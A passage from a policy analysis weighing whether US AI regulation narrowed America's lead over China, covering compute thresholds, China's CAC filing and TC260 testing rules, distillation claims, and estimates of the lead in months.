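| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" models | Applied from August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations | Not automatically |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | No |
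| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Only if distilled from a covered model |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | In force since 2 January 2025 | 10²³ operations to notify, 10²⁵ for a ban | Yes, some investors would have to notify |

The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if it judges the model powerful enough to pose similar risks. New York's legislators tried to cover such models with a clause on distillation. That clause would probably not have covered V3, even if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as Sacks alleged, because by Epoch AI's estimates OpenAI had not yet released a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

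Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute is only one of the things that determine a model's ability, and that new designs keep reducing how much of it developers need. They cite mixtures of experts and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation. A reporting duty could slow progress this way, but it does not seem to have deterred xAI.

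Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on AI policy, agree that any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. They still favour compute as a first filter because it tracks a model's ability fairly well, is hard to disguise, and usually lets a developer tell whether a planned model will be covered. They recommend updating the threshold regularly and combining it with tests of what a model can do. SB 1047 provided only for adjusting the dollar amount in its threshold for inflation, whereas Biden had told the Commerce Department to revise his threshold.

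A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. By then many will be well behind the best models, and their developers may be much smaller than the "well-resourced technology companies" the Commerce Department had in mind. This is a better argument against the order's threshold than anything that happened while the order was in force.

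### Rampell's account of the order

Alex Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz described the order differently when he argued that Biden's administration "ended up just limiting America's lead". He wrote that the order "sought to constrain compute under an arbitrary threshold" and to bar open source as a threat to national security.

The order let a company train a model with as many operations as it liked, provided it told the government once it went past 10²⁶. Calling that threshold arbitrary is fairer than calling it a limit, since Biden's officials presented the number as provisional. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the United States and the European Union chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten without explaining why.

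The order did not bar open source either. On models with published weights, it mentions "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as substantial security risks, and asks the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so. In July 2024, six months before R1, NTIA (2024) supported making powerful models widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting open weights, monitoring them and simply promoting them, and recommends monitoring. It concludes that the government should not restrict weights "at this time" but should keep the option of doing so for certain kinds of model.

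Rampell could reasonably answer that the option to impose restrictions was itself a threat. Another part of the order asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Someone planning an open model in 2024 could have read that as a warning. But this suggests only that Biden's officials might have imposed restrictions later, and Rampell wrote as if they already had.

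Rampell was also wrong that Trump had thrown out all of Biden's executive orders on AI. Three days before his essay appeared, Fox News reported that a recent order on building data centres and clean power was still in place. Later in the essay, he praises the United States for "a regulatory regime" that, unlike China's, appreciates entrepreneurship. That is hard to reconcile with the view that American rules had let China catch up.

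### Fear of rules that never took effect

A stronger argument is that proposed bills slowed American labs. Companies plan their models a year or more ahead, and in 2024 they had reason to think that publishing a powerful model's weights might soon become illegal or expensive. The ENFORCE Act, which would have created a power to ban such releases, had come close to passing. Ball points out that several prominent proposals from AI safety researchers, some with government funding, would have had similar effects. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to legal liability, which is a particular risk for companies that publish a model's weights because they cannot control what other people do with them.

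In law, a chilling effect occurs when people give up something legal because they fear future punishment. It is hard to observe, because a company that quietly drops a plan leaves no public record of it. Ball says that Meta, the one leading American developer that published its best models, was derided in Washington as often as it was applauded. That could plausibly have discouraged other developers from doing the same.

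Most of the secrecy has a simpler, commercial explanation, however. OpenAI earned a large margin on o1, which it could not have kept for long if it had given the weights away. Epoch AI also notes that a fairly small set of worked answers from a reasoning model is enough to teach another model to reason, which gives OpenAI a reason to hide its models' working as well. Meta kept publishing its best models throughout 2024, including while the California legislature was considering SB 1047.

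Even a strong chilling effect could explain only why the best open model was Chinese, not how a Chinese company caught up with o1, which OpenAI never intended to publish and which neither bill had stopped it from developing. At most, more open American models might have helped other American researchers make progress faster.

The state bills of 2025 came too late to matter for R1. DeepSeek had finished V3 by the time most legislatures began their sessions, and the hundreds of bills that worried Ball could not have distracted American engineers in 2024. They may have been a nuisance since then. Companies have to pay lawyers to follow them, and some would have imposed real burdens on developers and businesses that use AI. But no one has to comply with a bill unless it passes, and governors sometimes object to these burdens. In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on "high-risk" AI systems,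 citing economic growth.

### What complying with technology laws costs

Compliance can take a lot of engineering time. The Washington think tank ITIF writes in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. ITIF says Meta could have spent those hours developing its products.

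That is almost 1,800 times the Commerce Department's estimate for one company's reports under Biden's order, and it would still be about 180 times as much if the department's estimate was ten times too low. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest online platforms change how their services work, such as how they combine people's personal data, and changing a service used by hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of engineering. The reporting duty in Biden's order required companies to answer questions. Meta's experience therefore shows that a demanding law can occupy hundreds of skilled people, but it does not show that Biden's order did.

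The figure also doesn't support repealing American rules, since Meta would have to spend the same hours complying with EU rules whatever Congress or California decided. ITIF's complaint is about foreign regulation. Its one example of a delayed AI product is Microsoft's assistant, which the company launched late in Europe because it was unsure how the law applied. ITIF gives no indication that Microsoft or its partner OpenAI took longer to develop the underlying models.

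California's SB 53 is a better guide to how American state laws might burden developers. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must meet basic safety and transparency requirements. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing severe risks and reports summarising their catastrophic risk assessments. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that compute thresholds like SB 53's may impose "burdensome reporting" on harmless models, but they do not estimate how many hours the reporting would take or how much delay it would cause.

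Anthropic, which SB 53 covers, endorsed the bill before it passed and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point". In April 2026, three months after the law took effect, the company announced Claude Mythos, a model that alarmed the Treasury. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from producing that model, but one developer's record is thin evidence, particularly as Anthropic had been publishing its own safety framework for years and so had less to change than a newcomer would.

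### Other explanations of R1's success

DeepSeek could have caught up by speeding up, even if American companies had not slowed down, and there are several good reasons to think that it did speed up.

DeepSeek had excellent researchers. Ball called them world-class and wrote that policy "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers". Rampell, too, was not surprised that such an advance had come from China, citing the country's long run of first places in the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also had good chips. A flaw in the 2022 export rules had let it buy H800s, which Ball considered very close to the chips OpenAI was using.

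Epoch AI traces most of what went into R1 to DeepSeek's own work during 2024. In June of that year, DeepSeek published a technique called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. The reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 came from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics. In Epoch AI's view, most of the difficulty in building R1 lay in having a good, cheap base model, which V3 provided.

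The last step, teaching the model to reason, turned out to be easy to copy, and every competitor knew from o1 that the approach worked. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* argues more generally that "imitation is always easier than trailblazing", and that the field had advanced a great deal since GPT-4. American developers could then benefit from R1 in the same way. DeepSeek's paper was detailed enough for the newsletter article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, from Interconnects, to set out the training in four stages.

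DeepSeek may also have trained V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Ball thought this very likely, because V3's responses often identified it as an OpenAI model. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since V3 could have learned this from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the internet.

Sacks himself offered another explanation, that American companies had grown complacent and distracted. He gave Fox News the example of models that drew George Washington as black. He also credited DeepSeek with finding new ways to make models efficient, which he expected American companies to adopt.

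R1 alone cannot establish how much each of these contributed, because a single release doesn't show what DeepSeek or OpenAI would have done under different rules. It does show that a capable team could match o1 with a few thousand chips, about four months after OpenAI first demonstrated the method. Showing that regulation had narrowed the lead would require something like an internal record that a company postponed a launch because of the reporting duty. Comparing companies above and below the threshold would not be enough, since the order applied to the companies training the largest models, which were likely to be ahead anyway.

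## China's own rules on releasing AI models

When DeepSeek released R1, China had for seventeen months required companies to assess their public chatbots and file them with the government. No American developer had a comparable duty. This conflicts with the argument's second premise, which Sacks had treated as obvious, that Chinese companies faced no rules like those on American developers. But the Chinese rules dealt mostly with what chatbots say, especially about politics, and applied only to services for the Chinese public, so they may have had little bearing on the model that Americans downloaded in January 2025.

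### Which services the rules cover

The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven national regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. It covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that offer a model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send questions to the model.

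Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures don't define that phrase, but lawyers read it broadly. Dai's *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape*, an article from the law firm Dacheng, lists services that generate text, pictures, voices or video among those that must file. A chatbot for the general public would clearly be covered.

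Companies and universities are exempt while they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. DeepSeek could therefore train V3 and R1 without reporting to the CAC, whereas Biden's order required developers of large enough models to report during training. Businesses that run a model only for their own staff do not currently have to file either, according to *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide by the law firm Guantao for companies that use DeepSeek.

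### What a company has to do before launch

China has two filing procedures. In an algorithm filing, a company describes its service and the type of algorithm behind it, and attaches its own risk assessment. It must file within ten working days after launch, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local businesses. A model filing is more demanding. The company applies to the provincial internet office, which forwards the application to the CAC. If the application succeeds, the CAC publishes a filing number, which the company must show to users.

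For a public chatbot in China, a model filing amounts in practice to pre-approval, although the Measures do not state that a company has to wait for the CAC's consent. Dai writes that a service must pass its security assessment before filing, and that one that fails may not launch. In a 2025 paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, describe the CAC as "approving" applications.

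A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets the details of the assessment, and its drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, copyright infringement and unhelpful answers. The company has to look for these risks in its training data and the model's answers.

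Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, the company takes a sample, and it must leave the source out if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and software checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, which would be about 1.5 trillion tokens for a collection the size of V3's.

To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it should update every month. At least 50 questions must deal with each of the 17 risks that concern core socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 with each of the other 14. The company then draws 1,000 questions at random and checks the model's answers, first by hand, then with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and finally with a separate AI model trained to spot prohibited content. Under each method, at least 90%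 of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

An answer passes this test if it contains nothing prohibited, though summaries often describe the rule as a requirement to answer 90% of sensitive questions "correctly". A model could therefore do well by declining to discuss politics at all. TC260 closes this loophole with a further test. The company needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it then tests the model on at least 300 of each.

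| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, by each of three methods | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

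A company may run all these tests itself, and its senior managers sign the report. But according to the Carnegie paper, specialised CAC teams have also audited companies, paying particular attention to how their models answer politically sensitive questions.

A national standard based on TC260's document took effect in November 2025. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), keeps the 2,000 questions and the 90% pass mark, and lists DeepSeek among its drafters. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts in such a fast-moving and competitive industry.

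### Penalties, numbers and delays

If a service is already running when it fails its assessment, the company has to fix it or take it offline. For companies that never file, Dai lists suspension, removal from app stores, fines, loss of the business licence and criminal liability. The Measures themselves are milder. They refer to penalties in other laws, and where those laws don't cover a violation, officials are to start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. Officials suspend the service only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

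Officials do enforce the rules, at least against minor operators. Guantao reports that in the first half of 2024, Chongqing's internet regulator summoned the operators of several unfiled services and told them to stop at once. One operator was a small studio that offered access to ChatGPT. On 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. It told the developers that they lacked the permits required under China's earlier rules on deepfakes, according to the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

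The CAC reports how many services have completed a model filing. The figures up to December 2024 are in its annual report, which Cui (2025) summarised for China Daily in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Later figures are from CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) and two notices by the regulatory news service MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

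| Date | Services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| June 2025 | 439 |
| December 2025 | 748 |

Some published totals are much larger. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counts 3,739 registered tools in April 2025, but 3,234 of them come from an older register that covers many simpler programs, such as face-swapping apps. Apps that only send users' questions to a model another company has already filed go through a lighter registration with local officials. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 105 of these registrations by the end of 2024, and MLex reports 435 a year later.

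The CAC accepted about 14 services a month in the last months of 2023, 20 a month in 2024 and 37 a month in 2025. This suggests the procedure became easier or quicker, though the number of applicants must also have grown. The CAC's totals include only successful applications, so they do not show how many companies failed, gave up or were still waiting.

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that early on, some companies waited several months to hear whether they could launch. Others saw the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. Those waits were comparable to the 90 days in the voluntary US testing scheme that Trump rejected in May 2026.

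### Whether DeepSeek had to file

CGTN lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services that had completed the filing procedure by 31 March 2025. Trivium China found three DeepSeek entries in the two registers combined, the same number as Moonshot and far fewer than Alibaba's 66.

Neither source gives a date for DeepSeek's filing, so it is unclear whether the CAC had accepted the chatbot before R1 made it famous in January. Even if it had, officials may not have examined R1. TC260's rules require a company to repeat its own assessment after an important upgrade but do not mention a new approval. If the chatbot was already filed, DeepSeek might therefore have added R1 to it without waiting again, although the Measures also require companies to update their algorithm filings.

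The Measures don't mention open weights, so open models have no specific exemption, but they probably fall outside the rules because the Measures regulate services. TC260 describes a service as something a provider offers through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", such as a chat window or an API. A file that people download and run on their own computers doesn't fit that description, although the "etc." leaves some room for argument. On the most natural reading, DeepSeek needed to file its app and API for Chinese users but could publish R1's weights without asking permission.

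DeepSeek had a commercial reason to file anyway. Under TC260's rules, a company that builds a service for the public on someone else's model must use one that has completed the filing procedure. Without a filing, Chinese businesses could have downloaded R1 and experimented with it, but offering it to their customers would have broken the rules.

In January 2025, an American company could publish a model like R1 and launch a chatbot based on it without the government's consent. A Chinese company could probably publish the model without consent, but not launch the chatbot. Sacks was therefore wrong to suggest that China would obviously not burden its AI companies. A supporter of the second premise can fairly reply that Americans were most alarmed by a powerful Chinese model that anyone could download, and that DeepSeek probably did not need permission to release it.

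### How Beijing softened the rules in 2023

The CAC first proposed much stricter rules in April 2023. Its *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, recorded in AGORA, covered the research and development of generative AI products as well as services for the public. The draft would have required every provider, not only those that could influence public opinion, to apply for a security assessment before offering its service.

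The regulators dropped or weakened several other demands before July. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that providers no longer had to make users register under their real names, and that the regulators removed a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The draft had required companies to ensure that all their training data and output was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which Singer and Sheehan consider effectively impossible. Under the final text, companies need only take "effective measures" to improve their data in these respects. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that the new version was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on innovation.

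Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to China's position at the time. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had shown that Chinese developers were well behind. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, one of the lowest rates in decades, and youth unemployment was above 20% by June 2023. American limits on chip sales also seemed to threaten the industry's future. Chinese scholars held meetings and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, a sign in Chinese politics that it had gained influence. The government also postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

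### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan published his 2026 essay the day after Trump signed the revised order on voluntary testing. He was replying to the claim that regulating AI would make the United States fall behind China. He argues that for the previous four years China had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world, including more than half a dozen binding national regulations. When the Measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones and the gap looked likely to widen, but China largely caught up. Sheehan concludes that AI competition and regulation "are not incompatible".

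He adds that regulation did not cause the catch-up, and that Washington should not simply copy Beijing. In his view, policy matters much less than access to money, talented researchers and computing power. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build on a large scale. He also attributes the ground the United States had regained by 2026 to its companies' greater capital and computing power.

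Sheehan gives Chinese regulators some credit for keeping the burden on companies manageable. They issued narrow rules on particular problems instead of one large law, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. After years of reviewing test results they understood it much better, and Sheehan writes that this made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable.

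China regulated heavily and still caught up, which refutes the claim that a country must fall behind in AI if it requires developers to test models before release. It doesn't show that the rules imposed little burden, and there are good reasons to think they imposed more than that.

Some of the best evidence that strict rules have drawbacks comes from Sheehan's own earlier paper with Singer. Beijing abandoned its April 2023 draft when it found itself behind, evidently because Chinese leaders thought the draft would slow their companies down. American opponents of regulation believe the same about strict rules in general. Sheehan praises the flexibility of the Chinese system in his 2026 essay but does not mention this retreat. Still, the final version was what Singer and Sheehan call "highly burdensome", and it went much further than Biden's order or the voluntary testing scheme Trump signed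 in 2026. The episode therefore supports objections to extreme rules more than objections to modest ones.

Singer and Sheehan also describe a longer cycle in which Beijing tends to loosen its control of technology companies when it feels behind and to tighten it when it feels confident. After R1, officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. In March 2025 the government also adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. The cycle makes the Chinese record hard to interpret, because if success leads to regulation, a country can have both strict rules and successful companies even when the rules do some harm.

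Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the rules. Nobody can test this, but the rules did cause long waits and lead some companies to give up on generative AI. They probably slowed products more than research. DeepSeek could keep training models while it waited for a filing, and the hedge fund High-Flyer could pay for them. A delay of several months would have been much harder for a start-up that needed income from a public chatbot.

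Delay may also have hurt Chinese companies less than it would hurt American ones, which could lose customers in every market while waiting for a permit that a foreign competitor did not need. China's censorship and regulation had long shielded its technology companies from their main Western competitors, and this continued in 2023 with the removal of ChatGPT apps from a leading app store. A Chinese developer waiting for the CAC was therefore unlikely to lose its customers at home to OpenAI.

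In the same essay in which he praises DeepSeek, Rampell blames overregulation for a collapse in the number of Chinese start-ups. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If Chinese rules did that much damage, R1 came from a country that regulated its companies more heavily than the United States did, and American rules are a poor explanation for why the gap narrowed.

Rampell could answer that DeepSeek was a lucky exception with a rich parent company. That argument has some support, since venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2025, even as DeepSeek became famous. But Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow economic growth and geopolitical uncertainty as well as regulation. The government's harshest measures of recent years also had little to do with releasing AI models. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped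 the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wiped out most of the private tutoring industry.

### Political content and dangerous abilities

The most serious objection to using China as an example is that its tests cover different risks from those proposed in the United States, which mostly concern severe dangers such as biological weapons. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes the draft Chinese standard as primarily an attempt to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It includes pornography, hate speech and copyright infringement in this category, along with criticism of the Party.

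TC260 did tell companies in 2024 to pay attention to more extreme risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, or help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But these are not among the 31 risks that the question bank has to cover, and the document sets no pass mark for them, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

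The two kinds of test also place different burdens on developers. When a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan, its developer can block certain words or train the model to respond differently, then try again. Testing for help with biological weapons takes specialists and possibly laboratory work, and a bad result might mean that the company should not release the model at all, particularly with open weights. On the other hand, neither Biden's order nor the 2026 scheme called on developers to screen their training data for forbidden content, which is a large job. China's experience suggests that capable companies can cope with a lot of paperwork and testing, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a serious search for dangerous abilities would delay a release.

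A narrower version of the second premise was probably true in January 2025, since no Chinese regulator seems to have made DeepSeek test R1 for catastrophic risks before publishing it. Biden's order would not have required such tests for a model of that size either. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies announced voluntary safety commitments similar to those that AI developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

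## How long the US lead was, and what a release requirement would cost it

The argument's third premise is that the US lead is so short that any delay could lose it. Unlike the first two, this premise can be put into numbers, because several groups have estimated the lead in months and a law that made developers wait would specify the delay. Sacks put the lead at three to six months in January 2025 and, according to Fox Business, at six to nine months in June 2026, so by his estimates it had grown.

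### The gap when R1 came out

DeepSeek published results for R1 and o1 on the same 11 tests, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better than this suggests, because developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, R1 scores 139.7 and o1 scores 142.7. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only five weeks before R1, so anyone who compared just these two models could reasonably conclude that China had almost caught up.

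But OpenAI already had a stronger model, o3, the successor to o1. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On the index, o3 scores 147.1, more than seven points above R1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so seven points is roughly six months of progress.

Two estimates from the time agree fairly well with this. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies, and Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Both estimates concern V3, the base model. DeepSeek reproduced the reasoning step about four months after OpenAI first showed it, which made the US lead look shorter than it was.

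### Measurements since then

The main official estimates of the US lead come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56% on a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was then almost six months old.

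In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a statistical method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI ran the models on public and private tests containing thousands of tasks, then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. The older American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, from August 2025.

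On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of school mathematics competition problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to do well, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

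Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. It was about as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as an Anthropic model from February, four months older.

Epoch AI calculated that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The table extends this comparison with Epoch's later index scores, which run to mid-August 2026. It lists each American model that set a record on the index from September 2024 onward, and the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

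| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 8 |
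| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

The average is a little over six months. No Chinese model on the list had yet matched GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so any single row could be wrong by a couple of months. Still, the gap was about as narrow when R1 came out as at any time since. It did not steadily widen after Trump revoked Biden's order, though one might expect it to have done so if the order had significantly slowed US developers.

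Kimi K3 revived the claim that China had caught up with the US. Its release upset estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In its headline, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce newsletter *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind.

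These claims relied heavily on the tests where K3 did best. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 ranked first in front-end coding but scored about 39% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test for experts, where some American models came close to 90%. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) found that even on the benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six. K3 scored about five points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of four to five months at the usual pace.

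Sacks's estimate of six to nine months was therefore reasonable in June 2026, and perhaps slightly too high a month later. The lead may have grown since then. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because American companies and officials were cracking down on distillation.

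### Distillation and how China kept up

From the first week, people suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when Nature published the company's paper on R1. According to an article reprinted in Scientific American, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, some containing text written by other companies' models.

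The denial does not rule out indirect copying, and only DeepSeek can inspect all of its training data. But it is plausible for R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid o1's full working from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely certain, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's help.

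The accusations later spread to other Chinese companies. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

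K3's strengths and weaknesses are consistent with some distillation, though they don't prove it. thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled". British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain this. Distillation works best on subjects where the original model answers freely, and American developers try to stop their models from giving detailed help with attacks.

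Distillation can help Chinese companies narrow the gap even if American companies move quickly. A developer can copy a fast-moving competitor as easily as a regulated one, provided it can use the competitor's model. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert found it off-putting that American companies had such a "commanding resource lead" and still could not pull away. If Chinese companies are partly learning from American releases, new American models help them keep up.

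Delaying an American release would also delay some of Chinese companies' progress, which would limit how much of its lead the US lost. A Chinese company needs access to a model to distil it, so if an American developer releases a model 30 days later, the copying starts 30 days later too. Ideas that a release makes public, such as OpenAI's demonstration that reasoning models work, would reach Chinese companies later as well, though their own research would continue in the meantime.

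### What a 30-day or 90-day hold would cost

A law could turn the 30 days of government access in Trump's June 2026 order, or the 90 days in the draft he rejected, into a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a wait of *d* days would take 14 × *d*/365 points off the US lead at release, or about 1.2 points for 30 days and 3.5 points for 90. At the same rate, a lead of six to nine months equals 7 to 10.5 points. The table also includes a four-month lead, which is closer to the position just after K3.

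| Length of the US lead | Lead in index points | Share used up by 30 days | Share used up by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 | 25% | 74% |
| 6 months | 7 | 16% | 49% |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 11% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that American developers keep working on their next models during the hold, and that Chinese developers keep the same pace. It also assumes that the whole hold comes on top of the testing that companies already do. The lead would shrink by less if companies could run their own tests during the hold, or if the hold also delayed distillation. If a fraction *k* of Chinese progress depends on access to American releases, a hold of *d* days shrinks the lead by only (1 − *k*) × *d* days, but nobody has a good estimate of *k*.

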